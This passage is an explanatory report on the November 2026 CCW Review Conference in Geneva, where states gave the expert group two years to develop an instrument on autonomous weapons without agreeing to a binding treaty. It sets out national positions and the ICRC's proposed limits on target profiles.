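By the day the experts adopted their report, more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to start from.

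The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The legal news service JURIST reports that they gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Under the convention's consensus rule, all 128 parties have to agree, and the United States and Russia were among those that opposed a treaty mandate. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward".

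The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. It had praised the September paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance, so it does not object to the idea that people must exercise judgement. Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. A non-binding framework would suit both positions, since each government could decide which controls to write into software and which to leave to its officers.

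Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. Austria holds that humans must always remain in control and fears that separate national interpretations will undermine the law. Panama also stresses that if a weapon's attack amounts to a war crime, investigators must be able to identify the person legally responsible. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. It called the new mandate diluted and said the mandate would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

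The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. It wants to add two limits on target profiles, both of which it already supported, to the September elements. Profiles could include only objects that are military by nature, and they could not include people. In its working paper, the ICRC defends the first limit with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers.

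Engineers could put part of these rules into code by leaving buses and people out of the target profile, the list of what the weapon may attack. An inspector could confirm this by reading the profile if engineers wrote it by hand, but would have to test a profile learned from data, for instance by checking whether a man on a motorcycle would match it.
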